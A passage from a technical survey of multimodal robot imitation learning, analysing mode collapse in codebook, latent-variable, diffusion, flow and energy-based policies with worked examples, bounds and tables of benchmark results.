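| Kitchen, object positions | 4.01 | 3.62 | 3.89 | 4.07 |
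| Kitchen, camera images | 2.77 | 2.93 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| Ant | 3.55 | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.20 |
| Block pushing | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| Block pushing, UR3 arm | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

VQ-BeT had or shared the highest entropy on four of the five tasks, but mostly by very small margins. These figures also don't hold the starting position fixed, so they have the same weakness as BeT's block-pushing results. A policy can also have high entropy while doing the task poorly. The convolutional diffusion policy pushed only 0.47 of 2 blocks to their targets on average, yet its entropy was 1.94 out of a possible 2 bits.

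Larger codebooks didn't reliably add variety. In Kitchen, going from 256 to 4,096 combinations lowered entropy from 4.07 to 3.57 bits, while the number of completed tasks rose slightly. In Ant, a similar change raised entropy by 0.04 bits and reduced the number of goals reached.

When a real robot had to close a fridge and a toaster oven, VQ-BeT used both orders. This is more direct evidence that it kept two modes, although it succeeded in only 5 of 10 attempts.

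### Codebook collapse

Discrete codes avoid the usual cause of collapse in a continuous latent. If the prior gives C codes equal probability and the encoder always picks exactly one, the KL penalty is log C, whichever code it picks. The penalty therefore can't push the encoder to discard information about the mode, however large β is.

Codebooks can also collapse, leaving only a few entries in use. An entry moves only when an encoder output selects it, so an entry that starts far from all the outputs never moves. Meanwhile, training pulls the outputs towards the entries already in use, which makes those entries more likely to be selected again. The number of combinations in use limits how many modes the codes can distinguish, and if only one combination remains, the decoder is a regression policy.

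Datres and colleagues saw this instability in a simpler policy that trains its encoder, codebooks and decoder in a single stage. The policy has no network to predict the codes, so at deployment it draws each one at random, with equal probability for every codebook entry. They replaced unused entries during training, a standard precaution. The table shows averages over three training runs on the four navigation tasks.

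| Task | Modes | Success rate | Mode coverage | Best success rate among the other seven policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 67% | 67% | 96% |
| Corridor | 16 | 52% | 94% | 48% |
| Radial | 16 | 52% | 99% | 49% |

The single-stage policy had the highest success rate on both 16-mode tasks, by three or four points, but its success rate was much lower than the others' on the easier tasks. Datres and colleagues report complete collapse on Sequential, and the averages of 67% suggest that one of the three runs failed while the other two worked almost perfectly.

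The Circle results suggest the same all-or-nothing behaviour. A policy that had dropped one of the two routes would have 50% coverage and zero entropy. Because average coverage (60%) and average entropy (0.59 of the maximum) are almost equal, this can have happened in almost none of the evaluations. The policy must have found both routes in about 60% of the evaluations and neither in the rest.

Datres and colleagues blame the training dynamics and the use of the codebook, and suggest that training in two stages might be more stable. There is good reason to expect this, because the decoder in VQ-BeT's first stage doesn't receive the observation and can reproduce a varied dataset only if the codes carry information. A single-stage decoder receives both the codes and the observation. On most robot tasks the observation explains much of the action, so the decoder can lower its loss considerably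 without using the codes.

The single-stage policy also scored below 0.05 on Push-T, where VQ-BeT reached 0.68 from camera images. Mode collapse may not be the main cause of the low score. The policy samples its codes independently of the observation, and a policy using a continuous latent with a fixed prior and aggregate matching failed on Push-T for the same reason.

### One category for each behaviour

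A CVAE can also use a categorical latent, which takes one of K values, instead of a continuous one. *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* tested this in 2019. The encoder infers a category from a demonstration, and the decoder learns to act according to that category. After training, the user can select a behaviour by choosing its category. The policy performed about as well as one trained with the true behaviour labels.

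In the steering example, two equally likely categories can identify the mode with a penalty of 0.69 nats, compared with 1.20 for the Gaussian encoder. Keeping the mode therefore lowers the loss for β up to about 1.3, rather than 0.76. Collapse is still possible because this encoder, unlike a codebook, outputs probabilities, and it can reduce the penalty to zero by giving every category the same probability.

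The problem is harder when recordings, such as videos, show what happened but not which actions caused it. The model then has to infer latent actions that explain each change from one observation to the next. *Mode Priors Prevent Mode Collapse when Imitating Latent Policies from Observations* (Struckmeier and Kyrki, 2023) traces collapse here to poor starting values combined with demonstrators who always act the same way in the same situation. Its method, ILPO-MP, groups the changes into clusters and uses them as a mode prior, which guides the model early in training on which changes should have different latent actions.

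### Training only the closest sample

All of these latent-variable methods need an encoder, or at least a clustering step, to decide which code belongs to which demonstration. Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, find the code by trial and error instead. For each demonstrated action a, their method draws N codes from the prior, calculates the policy's action for each, and trains the policy only on the code whose action comes closest. The loss is

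L = average over demonstrations of minⱼ |f(zⱼ, s) − a|²

Suppose there are two codes, and the untrained policy maps them to the actions −0.1 and +0.2. Training moves whichever action is closer to the demonstration, so a right turn at +1 moves the second action to the right, and a left turn at −1 moves the first to the left. If training instead picked a code at random each time, it would train both codes on left and right turns, and both actions would end up near 0.

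With a fixed number of codes, this is a form of expectation maximisation that assigns each demonstration entirely to the closest code. K-means uses the same rule, but in BeT it runs before training and ignores the observation. In this method, the policy learns what each code means at each observation.

For behaviour cloning, Vahabpour and colleagues assign each demonstration the single code that gives the lowest average error across it. During a rollout, the policy draws one code at the start and keeps it, so a change of code can't make it switch modes halfway.

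Searching a latent with many dimensions takes many samples. If covering one dimension takes 10 samples, covering three takes 1,000. Vahabpour and colleagues therefore also offer a version that searches one block of dimensions at a time. With one dimension per block, it would need only 30 samples.

### Comparison with adversarial imitation

Vahabpour and colleagues compared their method with two versions of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrators'. GAIL is not behaviour cloning, because the policy learns by acting in the environment and receives a reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as a demonstration.

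GAIL tends to drop modes. With an ideal discriminator, and ignoring a bonus for randomness, it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the policy and the demonstrators from an equal mixture of the two. In the steering example, always driving into the obstacle gives the maximum divergence of 1 bit, while always turning right gives only 0.31 bits, even though its forward KL is infinite. A real discriminator makes mode dropping worse, because each right turn on its own looks like a demonstration.

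InfoGAIL gives the policy a random code and rewards it if another network can predict the code from the behaviour. Different codes should then produce recognisably different behaviour, but the differences may not match the demonstrated modes. For example, two codes could produce right turns at different speeds, which would also be easy to tell apart. VAE-GAIL instead encodes each demonstration into a continuous latent and gives this latent to both the policy and the discriminator.

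The table gives average rewards over 100 rollouts for simulated walking robots. The demonstrators moved in different directions or at different speeds, and each mode has its own reward. "Closest code" is the behaviour-cloning method, and the next column gives results for that method combined with GAIL.

| Task | Closest code | Closest code + GAIL | InfoGAIL | VAE-GAIL | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
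| Ant, 6 directions | 1,073 | 1,023 | −15 | −573 | 1,032 |
| Humanoid, 6 directions | 5,996 | 5,458 | 1,334 | 2,286 | 6,207 |
| Walker2d, 6 speeds | 1,915 | 1,699 | 947 | 1,184 | 1,965 |
| Hopper, 6 speeds | 2,222 | 2,015 | 1,217 | 1,066 | 2,230 |
| HalfCheetah, forwards or backwards | 222 | 1,533 | 484 | 84 | 1,686 |

On the first four tasks, the closest-code policy nearly matched or slightly exceeded the demonstrators, and both GAIL variants were far behind. But on HalfCheetah, the closest-code policy averaged only 222, with a standard deviation of 957, and adding GAIL raised the average to 1,533. Vahabpour and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, which practice in the environment helps to overcome.

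Practice with GAIL also made the policy more robust. When the researchers switched the Ant's code mid-run, a robot trained only on recordings often fell over on sharp turns. With GAIL added, it managed all six directions.

The scores somewhat overstate how well every method performs, because they come from each method's best training iteration, and the researchers matched codes to modes afterwards in the way that gave the highest reward. This is a fair test of whether the codes separate the modes, but it doesn't measure how often a policy would choose each mode by itself.

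### What the closest sample doesn't guarantee

A low closest-sample loss means that every demonstration has at least one nearby sample, so the policy can't drop a mode. If it always turned right, each left-turn demonstration would add a squared error of about 4. But the loss doesn't depend on the other samples, and the robot may draw any of them.

Suppose z is uniform between 0 and 1. The policy turns left (−1) when z is below 0.25 and right (+1) when z is above 0.75, and its action rises gradually from −1 to +1 in between. With 20 samples per demonstration, at least one falls in the correct quarter 99.7% of the time, so the loss is close to its minimum. At deployment, however, half of the draws produce actions between the two modes.

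The proportions can also be wrong. If only 5% of codes lead to a left turn, a search over 50 samples still finds one 92% of the time. The policy could turn left in 5% of rollouts when the demonstrators did so in half, and the loss would barely increase. A larger search makes it easier to find a match for every demonstration, but it also constrains the remaining samples less. With only one sample per demonstration, the policy averages the modes.

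Some codes may never win, just as a mixture component that starts too far from the data gets almost no training. The component's weight shrinks, but the policy still draws a code that never wins as often as before, and that code may keep producing an action that nobody demonstrated.

The task matters when interpreting these results. In one of Vahabpour and colleagues' tests, a simulated arm had to reach points spread throughout a cube. The closest-code policy reached every target when given the code that best matched the demonstration. With random codes, it covered the cube almost as evenly as the demonstrators did, with an entropy of 2.05 nats compared with 2.18. However, the points form one continuous range, so a code between two others leads to another valid point, whereas in a task with an obstacle it could lead to a collision.

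*IMLE Policy* (Rana, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies closest-sample training, in the form of implicit maximum likelihood estimation (IMLE), to action chunks. The network turns random noise and an observation into a chunk in one step. For each demonstrated chunk, training generates several candidates, discards any already within a set distance of the demonstration, and moves the closest remaining one toward it. If training kept the discarded candidates, it would concentrate on noise samples that already work, which are not typical of those the robot draws at deployment.

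On average, IMLE Policy needed 38% less data than the methods it was compared with to reach the same performance, and it cut the time to generate an action by 97.3% relative to a standard diffusion policy. The rejection step trains more of the noise space, which should reduce the number of poor samples. However, it doesn't penalise invalid chunks directly, and the loss doesn't require the policy to choose each mode as often as the demonstrators did.

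## How many separate modes can a diffusion or flow policy represent?

Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into an action chunk in a series of steps. They have no latent code that represents the mode, so the mode depends on which noise the policy draws. An ideal policy can reproduce any number of modes in the right proportions, but a real one is limited by how sharply its output can change as the noise changes.

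### How a diffusion policy works

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted diffusion from image generation to robot control. In each training step, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk A, picks a noise level k at random and adds Gaussian noise ε of that size to every number in the chunk. The network receives the noisy chunk, the observation s and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise:

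L = |ε − ε_θ(s, A + ε, k)|²

At deployment, the policy starts from a chunk of pure noise and repeats the update

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α(Aᵏ − γ ε_θ(s, Aᵏ, k) + fresh noise)

from the highest noise level down to zero, where α and γ are preset numbers that vary with k. Each update removes part of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount back. A variant called DDIM can leave out the fresh noise and skip levels. On their real robots, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used only 10 steps to produce a chunk, which took 0.1 seconds.

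The loss is a squared error, so the network still learns an average, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced the current noisy chunk. Suppose the two clusters in the steering example are single points at −1 and +1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, a noisy action of +1 could have come from either turn, and the average clean action given that noisy action is 0.11. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a noisy action of +0.3 almost certainly came from a right turn, and the average is 0.997. The early steps therefore move the action toward a point between the modes, and the later steps move it toward a single mode.

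The initial noise and the noise added during denoising both influence which mode the policy samples. Chi and colleagues illustrate this with a Push-T scene in which the robot can go round the block on either side. Their policy used both sides across rollouts but kept to one within each, whereas BeT failed to commit to a side. The example doesn't show how often policies use both sides, and the ten policies in Zhang and colleagues' later Push-T tests nearly always preferred one direction.

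### How a flow policy works

A flow policy uses the same recipe as the flow prior described earlier, but it generates actions instead of latent codes. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, train the network on mixtures of noise z and a demonstrated chunk a:

xₜ = (1 − t)z + ta

The network learns to predict the velocity a − z, again with squared error, and the policy follows the predicted velocities from noise at t = 0 to an action chunk at t = 1.

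Many straight training paths cross at the same point, some leading to a left turn and some to a right turn, and the network learns their average velocity there. This average is enough to reproduce the demonstrators' distribution. As points move along the training paths, the change in their density at any place depends only on the average velocity there, which determines how many points flow in and out. If every point followed the local average velocity instead, individual points would end up elsewhere, but their overall distribution would be the same at every moment. At t = 1, this is the distribution of the demonstrated actions, with every mode in its original proportion.

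### Why one step returns the mean

This argument requires very small steps. At t = 0, the input is pure noise and contains no information about the demonstrated chunk. The best prediction of a − z is therefore m − z, where m is the mean of the actions demonstrated at that observation. A policy that covers the whole distance in one step outputs

z + (m − z) = m

whatever the noise was. A one-step flow policy trained this way is a regression policy, and it averages the modes completely. (Pan and colleagues build their regression policies from the same networks, by setting both the noise and the time to zero.) Distilled policies, which also act in one or a few steps, avoid this problem because they train on a different target.

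The steering example shows how quickly extra steps help. With point modes at −1 and +1, the ideal velocity is (tanh(xt / (1 − t)²) − x) / (1 − t), so the output can be calculated for any number of steps. In the table, an output counts as between the modes if it is more than 0.2 from both.

| Steps | Outputs between the modes | Slope of the output at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 1 |
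| 4 | 8% | 11 |
| 10 | 0.02% | about 4,500 |

The slope is the change in the final action per unit change in the initial noise. Because the slopes of successive steps multiply, ten steps can produce a slope of about 4,500 even though no single step has a slope above 90. These figures assume that the network outputs the ideal velocity exactly. A trained network usually outputs a smoother version, which lowers the slope and leaves more outputs between the modes.

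### The smoothness limit

With a fixed observation and a deterministic sampler, the policy is a continuous map from noise to actions. Gaussian noise covers one connected region, but the modes have gaps between them. If one noise sample produces a left turn and another produces a right turn, any continuous path between the two samples must include noise values that produce actions in the gap.

In one dimension, suppose the output rises in a straight line from −1 to +1 with slope L as the noise z increases, and is constant on either side. The rise covers an interval of z with width 2/L. At a slope of 20, the interval runs from z = −0.05 to z = +0.05 and contains about 4% of draws from a standard normal distribution. At a slope of 2, it runs from −0.5 to +0.5 and contains 38%. Reducing this share, the bridge mass, to 1% requires a slope of about 80.

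A smooth policy can also put less probability between the modes by dropping one of them. If the rise at slope 2 runs from z = 1.5 to z = 2.5 instead, only 6% of draws fall between the modes, but 93% lead to a left turn and 0.6% to a right turn. A limit on slope can therefore cause either averaging or mode dropping, depending on where the transition lies.

The formal result comes from Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*. They studied models that turn Gaussian noise into data, and measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere in the map. To reproduce two equally common Gaussian modes exactly, with standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, the Lipschitz constant must be at least

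σ exp(d² / 8σ²)

In the steering example, with d = 2 and σ = 0.1, exact reproduction requires a slope of about 5 × 10²⁰. No neural network will come close to that, but a slope of only 20 already reduces the bridge mass to 4%.

Salmona and colleagues also trained three kinds of model on 50,000 samples from two well-separated bell curves. A variational autoencoder generated both modes but also many values between them. A generative adversarial network, which is trained against a discriminator as in GAIL, left out parts of the distribution. When they limited its slope to at most 1, it concentrated on one mode. The diffusion model produced both modes with few values in between, even though its network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. They suggest this is probably because sampling applies the network many times, so the complete map can be much steeper than a single pass through it.

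In the test on noisy copies of two handwritten digits, a 3 and a 7, the diffusion model kept the digits separate but generated them in the wrong proportions. Adding fresh noise at every step doesn't remove the smoothness limit, because the noise from all the steps can be treated as one longer random input, and the map from that input to the action is still continuous.

### A bound on the number of modes

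Datres and colleagues apply this reasoning to the complete sampling map of a robot policy and extend it to many modes. They count a mode as represented if the policy produces it with a probability above a threshold τ. If L is the map's Lipschitz constant and Δ is the smallest gap between two modes, the number of represented modes N satisfies

N ≤ 1 + ⌊ [2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ)] × L/Δ ⌋

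where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

The proof starts from the regions of noise that lead to each mode. Crossing a gap of Δ requires moving the noise by at least Δ/L, so any two regions are at least that far apart. Each region therefore has a border of width Δ/(2L) that overlaps no other region's border. A theorem about Gaussian distributions gives the minimum probability of a region together with its border. These probabilities add up to at most 1, which limits the number of regions. The result doesn't depend on the number of dimensions and also applies to the decoder of a CVAE.

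For 16 modes, this bound is very loose. At a threshold of 1%, the factor in front of L/Δ is about 545, so the policy needs an L/Δ of only 15/545, or 0.028. At that sensitivity, the noise has to move a distance of about 36 to cross one gap, but two random draws of noise for the 120-number chunks in the navigation tasks are typically only 15.5 apart.

A second result from the same proof is more informative, because the borders consist entirely of noise that leads to invalid actions. If B is the bridge mass and φ is the height of the standard normal curve, then

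L × B ≥ (N − 1) × (Δ/2) × φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

For 16 modes at a threshold of 1%, this becomes (L/Δ) × B ≥ 0.20. A policy with 10% bridge mass needs an L/Δ of at least 2, and one with 1% needs at least 20. Because 16 modes with at least 1% of the probability each leave at most 84% for invalid actions, even a policy with the largest possible bridge mass needs an L/Δ of about 0.24, nearly nine times what the first bound requires. If every mode must get at least 6%, close to an even share, keeping the bridge mass at 1% requires an L/Δ of about 89.

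In the one-dimensional example with a slope of 20, the formula gives a minimum bridge mass of about 2%, half the true value, so the bound is reasonably tight. But it is only a minimum, and a sharp map can produce many invalid actions for other reasons.

### Measurements on the navigation tasks

Datres and colleagues tested the trade-off on a flow policy with 10 sampling steps and a diffusion policy with 100 deterministic steps. For each task, they drew 4,096 noise samples and chose 100 pairs that led to valid paths in different modes. They then decoded 101 evenly spaced points along the straight line between the two samples in each pair and checked each resulting path.

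The sensitivity in the table is the steepest change found between the last valid path in one mode and the first valid path in the other, divided by the distance between the modes. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Policy | Task | Modes | Invalid share of interpolated points | Sensitivity (L/Δ) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Circle | 2 | 0% | 7.9 | 94% |
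| Flow | Sequential | 4 | 0.1% | 17.7 | 91% |
| Flow | Radial | 16 | 53% | 2.6 | 49% |
| Flow | Corridor | 16 | 59% | 1.7 | 44% |
| Diffusion | Circle | 2 | 0% | 7.7 | 100% |
| Diffusion | Sequential | 4 | 0.05% | 20.6 | 89% |
| Diffusion | Radial | 16 | 55% | 3.5 | 44% |
| Diffusion | Corridor | 16 | 58% | 2.1 | 41% |

The pattern fits the theory. On the two easier tasks, the policies switched abruptly from one mode to another and almost never produced an invalid path in between. On the 16-mode tasks, they changed gradually, and more than half of the interpolated points were invalid. The diffusion policy was only slightly more sensitive than the flow policy on these tasks despite taking ten times as many steps, so the main problem is probably not a lack of sampling steps.

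The invalid share in the table comes from the interpolation test, which follows lines between modes, whereas the bridge mass depends on noise drawn in the usual way. They are different measures, although both are slightly above 50% on the hard tasks. Many points on the interpolation lines are very unusual as noise. A random vector of 120 numbers typically has a length of about 11, but the midpoint between two such vectors has a length of about 7.7, and only about one draw in a million is that short. The shares in the table are also approximate, because the paper's main text gives lower values for the flow policy, 46% on Radial and 55% on Corridor.

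The sensitivities are lower bounds on the true Lipschitz constant. On Circle, the steepest change occurred over a noise distance of 0.155, which is one step of the 101-point grid, so the real transition could be much sharper than the measured 7.9. Measuring it would require a finer grid.

It is also unclear how many of the failures on the 16-mode tasks are due to smoothness. If the flow policy's true sensitivity on Corridor were 1.7, representing all 16 modes at the 1% threshold would force a bridge mass of at least 12%, but the policy failed in 56% of rollouts. The discrete-code policy, which has no continuous noise between its codes, did only slightly better on both 16-mode tasks. Much of the difficulty therefore probably comes from something the policies share, such as the small number of demonstrations per route.

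The theory gives a reason to be cautious with training methods that keep networks smooth, such as penalties on large slopes. These methods can make training more stable, but Datres and colleagues warn that they may also push a policy towards mode collapse.

### Scoring actions instead of generating them

A policy can avoid the smoothness limit if it doesn't use a continuous map to turn noise into actions. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) trained a network that takes an observation and a candidate action and outputs a number called the energy, which should be low for actions the demonstrators would take. The robot then searches for the action with the lowest energy.

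Training compares each demonstrated action a with random counterexamples a₁, a₂ and so on, typically 256 of them. The loss is

L = −log [ e^(−E(s, a)) / (e^(−E(s, a)) + Σⱼ e^(−E(s, aⱼ))) ]

which is small if the demonstrated action has a much lower energy than the counterexamples.

In the steering example, the energy could be the distance to the nearer mode, min(|a − 1|, |a + 1|). Its slope never exceeds 1, yet it has two separate minima, at −1 and +1, with higher energy between them. This also works when the correct action jumps as the observation changes, because the energy of one minimum can rise gradually above that of the other while the best action switches at once. Florence and colleagues prove that a continuous energy function can represent any such set of actions, provided that the set includes its limit points. The energy function's Lipschitz constant can stay bounded however abrupt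 the jump is.

This doesn't guarantee that the robot uses every mode. The search returns the candidate with the lowest energy, so a small error in the energy can decide which mode the robot uses. If the right turn's energy is lower by 0.1, choosing between the two minima with probabilities proportional to e^(−E) would give 52% right turns, but a perfect search would pick the right turn every time. This may be why Chi and colleagues found that an implicit policy favoured one side in their Push-T scene.

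The search also takes time at every decision. The basic version draws 16,384 random actions, keeps more copies of the low-energy ones, adds a little noise and repeats this for three rounds. On the real robot, a smaller search with 1,024 samples took 7.2 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 milliseconds for a regression policy, which is fast enough for most robots. The number of action dimensions is a tighter limit. In a test with 2,000 demonstrations, the basic search stopped working beyond five dimensions. Two other versions, one that searches a dimension at a time and one that follows the energy's gradient, worked reliably up to 16, but a chunk of ten actions for a seven-joint arm has 70.

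The gradient version also brings back part of the original problem. It starts from random actions and moves them downhill in small steps, so if the gradient varies smoothly, the result is again a continuous function of the starting noise. Diffusion policies work similarly but learn the downhill direction directly. Chi and colleagues point out that this removes the need for counterexamples, which often make energy-based training unstable.

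Florence and colleagues compared implicit policies with regression policies on a real robot arm, in 60 trials per task. When the robot could push a red and a green block into either of two targets in either order, the implicit policy succeeded in 88% of trials and the regression policy in 55%. When the order and targets were fixed, the rates were 85% and 35%. The gap was larger on the task with fewer options, and it was largest, 83% against 7%, on a task that required fitting a block into a slot with 1 mm of tolerance. Being able to make abrupt changes seems to have helped these robots at least as much as being able to represent several modes.

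## Why do trained diffusion and flow policies settle on one mode, and what restores the others?

Zhang and colleagues trained ten diffusion policies on Push-T. Each policy nearly always rotated the block in one direction, and eight did so in all 50 of their rollouts. The preferred direction varied between training runs, so the task itself didn't favour either. A diffusion policy should easily be able to represent two modes, so the policies must have lost the other direction during training.

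### What the trained network fails to learn

To check whether the sampling procedure was at fault, Zhang and colleagues built a denoiser that needs no neural network. If the chunks demonstrated at one observation are a₁, a₂ and so on, the best prediction of the clean chunk behind a noisy chunk x is a weighted average:

D(x) = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−|x − aᵢ|² / 2σ²)

and σ is the size of the noise. Each demonstrated chunk counts in proportion to how likely it is to have produced x. With the same sampler as the trained policies, this formula rotated the block in both directions about equally often. The sampler can therefore preserve both modes if the denoiser is accurate.

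The trained networks were far from accurate. From the same 256 noise samples, the formula produced chunks close to 174 different demonstrated ones, spread over both directions, while the trained policies' outputs were close to only 2.6 on average. For three of the ten policies, every output was close to the same demonstrated chunk. The trained policies had lost the other mode and nearly all the variation within their preferred one.

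Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly the prediction depends on the mode. They moved the noisy chunk along the line between the two modes' centres and recorded how much the predicted clean chunk changed. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the prediction changed by 4.29 for the formula and by 0.24, or 5.6% as much, for the trained networks.

The steering example shows why such a weak response is dangerous. With noise of size 1, the best prediction rises from −0.76 to +0.76 as the noisy action moves from −1 to +1. With 5.6% of that response, it rises only from −0.04 to +0.04. If the network also has an error of 0.05 towards the right, its prediction is positive over the whole range, so every noisy action in that range drifts to the right. At full strength, the same error would hardly matter, because it would only move the switching point from 0 to −0.05. Errors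 this small can easily differ between training runs, which would explain why the preferred side also differs.

### Random pairing of noise and actions

Zhang and colleagues trace the weak response to the way diffusion training pairs each demonstrated action chunk with random noise unrelated to its content. Robot actions have few dimensions compared with images, and chunks from different modes can lie close together, so left and right turns overlap across a wide range of noise levels. In the overlap, the correct prediction is close to the average of the two. The network has to learn from limited data to switch from this average to two separate predictions as the noise shrinks.

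The formula is the exact solution to the same training problem, and it keeps both modes even with random pairing. The claim is only that random pairing makes this solution hard for a network to learn. The best evidence comes from changing only the pairing.

### Matching actions to nearby noise

Immiscible Diffusion Policy makes only that change. For each batch of training chunks, it draws an equal number of noise samples. It rescales the chunks so that each number in them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the batch. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment of noise to chunks with the smallest total distance.

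Suppose a batch contains the actions −1 and +1 and the noise samples +0.6 and −0.3. Pairing −1 with +0.6 and +1 with −0.3 gives a total distance of 2.9. Swapping the noise samples reduces it to 1.1, so the algorithm swaps them.

With perfect matching in the steering example, right turns get only positive noise and left turns only negative noise. With noise of size 3, a noisy action of +2 can only have come from a right turn, so the best prediction is +1, compared with 0.22 under random pairing. The network can therefore learn separate predictions for the two modes even at high noise levels.

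Matching is looser for real chunks because they contain many numbers, but it still raised the response to mode differences from 5.6% to about 45% of the formula's response. It requires no mode labels and leaves the network and sampler unchanged.

### Results on seven tasks

Besides Push-T, Zhang and colleagues tested four simulated tasks with two robot arms and two tasks on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The modes in these tasks differed in which arm acted and, in the four-mode tasks, also in how the robot placed or rotated the object. All modes were equally suitable from the starting positions. Each simulated task had 206 demonstrations and each real task had 80, split evenly or nearly evenly among the modes.

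| Task | Modes | Least-used mode, random pairing | Same mode, matched pairing | Success, random pairing | Success, matched pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (score) | 2 | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 2 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 2 | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place Shoe | 4 | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code | 4 | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
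| Fruit-to-Plate (real) | 2 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can-to-Bin (real) | 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The rarer mode became more common on every task, but results on Push-T varied widely between training runs. The Push-T average has a standard error of 7.6 points across ten policies, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 points. This would fit seven policies with an even split and three that still used only one direction, so matching may have worked very well in most runs and not at all in a few.

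Success fell on five of the seven tasks. On the humanoid, the drops were three and two rollouts out of 20, which could be chance. The largest simulated drop was on Rotate QR Code, where the mode that matching restored succeeded in only two of its five rollouts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the policy was still learning this mode, but it accounts for only three of the policy's 12 failures. Another five came from a mode that the randomly paired policy had used in only 7% of rollouts. Most of the failures were therefore in the two modes that were largely missing after ordinary training.

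The timing of the matching also matters, because ordinary training increasingly concentrates the policy on one mode. On Push-T, Zhang and colleagues started matching at three different epochs (passes through the training data).

| Matching starts at epoch | Share of preferred direction | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4% | 90.3% |
| 50 | 65.0% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 77.3% | 95.8% |

Starting immediately lowered the task score, and starting late restored less of the other direction. The recommended rule is to start at the first checkpoint with a task score of at least 60%, provided every mode still appears in test rollouts. Someone has to recognise the modes in those rollouts, so the full procedure is not entirely label-free.

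### Does matching bias the policy?

Although matching only reshuffles the noise within a batch, it can make the noise depend on the observation, as aggregate matching can with latent codes. If a batch combines a corridor where everyone turned left with one where everyone turned right, matching pairs the first corridor with only negative noise. At deployment, half of the noise drawn in that corridor is positive, and the network may steer into the wall because it was never trained on this combination.

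Cheng and Schwing (2025), in *The Curse of Conditions*, analyse this problem in image generation. If matching noise to images ignores the condition (such as the requested type of image), the model trains on noise from a skewed distribution that differs for each condition, but at deployment it receives noise from the full distribution. They add a penalty for matching across different conditions.

The same bias affects robot policies. Sochopoulos, Malkin and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Flow-based Visuomotor Policies via Conditional Optimal Transport Couplings*, compared flow policies that generate each action chunk in four steps. Matching noise to actions without regard to the observation lowered the score from 0.877 to 0.712 on Push-T, and from 0.797 to 0.740 on average over six tasks. When they sorted the observations into 64 clusters and penalised matches between clusters, the policy scored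 0.878 on Push-T and 0.818 on average with only two steps.

Zhang and colleagues' matching also ignores the observation, and they didn't test for this bias. The unchanged Push-T score suggests it did little harm there. The policies trained with random pairing before matching began, so they had already learned to handle any noise at any observation. The demonstrations also include both directions at the tested starting position, so noise from both sides occurs in training. But the lower score when matching began at epoch 0 is consistent with this bias, which could also have contributed to the lower success on other tasks.

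Adding a large enough observation penalty to their method would remove the bias, but it is unclear how much of the restored variety would survive. Real recordings rarely contain the same observation twice, so with a very large penalty each chunk would keep its own random noise, and the original problem would return.

### Is flow matching inherently limited?

Zhai and colleagues designed their Variational Flow-Matching Policy (VFP) to solve what they see as a more basic problem. Where training paths cross, a flow network can learn only their average velocity. The remaining error is the variance of the velocities at each point, averaged over all points, and no amount of data or training can reduce it. Zhai and colleagues conclude that ordinary flow policies are fundamentally limited in representing several modes.

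The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that the policy's actions are wrong. The irreducible error measures how unpredictable the random pairing is. In the steering example, the velocities at the start have a variance of about 1, so even an ideal network's loss is well above zero. Yet with ten steps, that network leaves only 0.02% of outputs between the modes.

Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, prove a general version of this point. An exact flow divides the starting noise into regions, one for each mode, and each region has the same probability as its mode has in the demonstrations. If demonstrators go left 10% of the time, 10% of the noise leads left. The theorem assumes a continuous flow, which can't leave the gap between modes completely empty, so the final actions must keep a trace of noise. In a real policy, the mode changes only if the error is large enough to carry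 the final action across the boundary between modes, which is most likely for noise near the edge of a region.

FlowPolicy's failure on D3IL's obstacle task reflects a limit of one-step generation, not of flow matching in general. Its 2% success rate is the main evidence for the supposed general limit, but it generates each chunk in a single step, and plain flow matching returns the mean in that setting. On the same task, a diffusion policy without a mode latent succeeded in 89% of rollouts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured 79.8% for an ordinary flow policy in *Source-Lifted Flow Matching for Intervenable Multimodal Imitation*. Their own method took ten steps, and their ordinary policy probably did too.

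Ma and colleagues ran an ordinary flow policy 1,000 times on a navigation task with four routes. The 939 successful rollouts split 20%, 26%, 28% and 26% across those routes.

### How VFP splits up the modes

VFP is still useful when a robot needs an action chunk in one step. Its latent code assigns a weight to each of its flow networks, called experts. During training, each expert's loss is multiplied by its weight, so experts can specialise in different modes. At deployment, only the expert with the largest weight produces the action.

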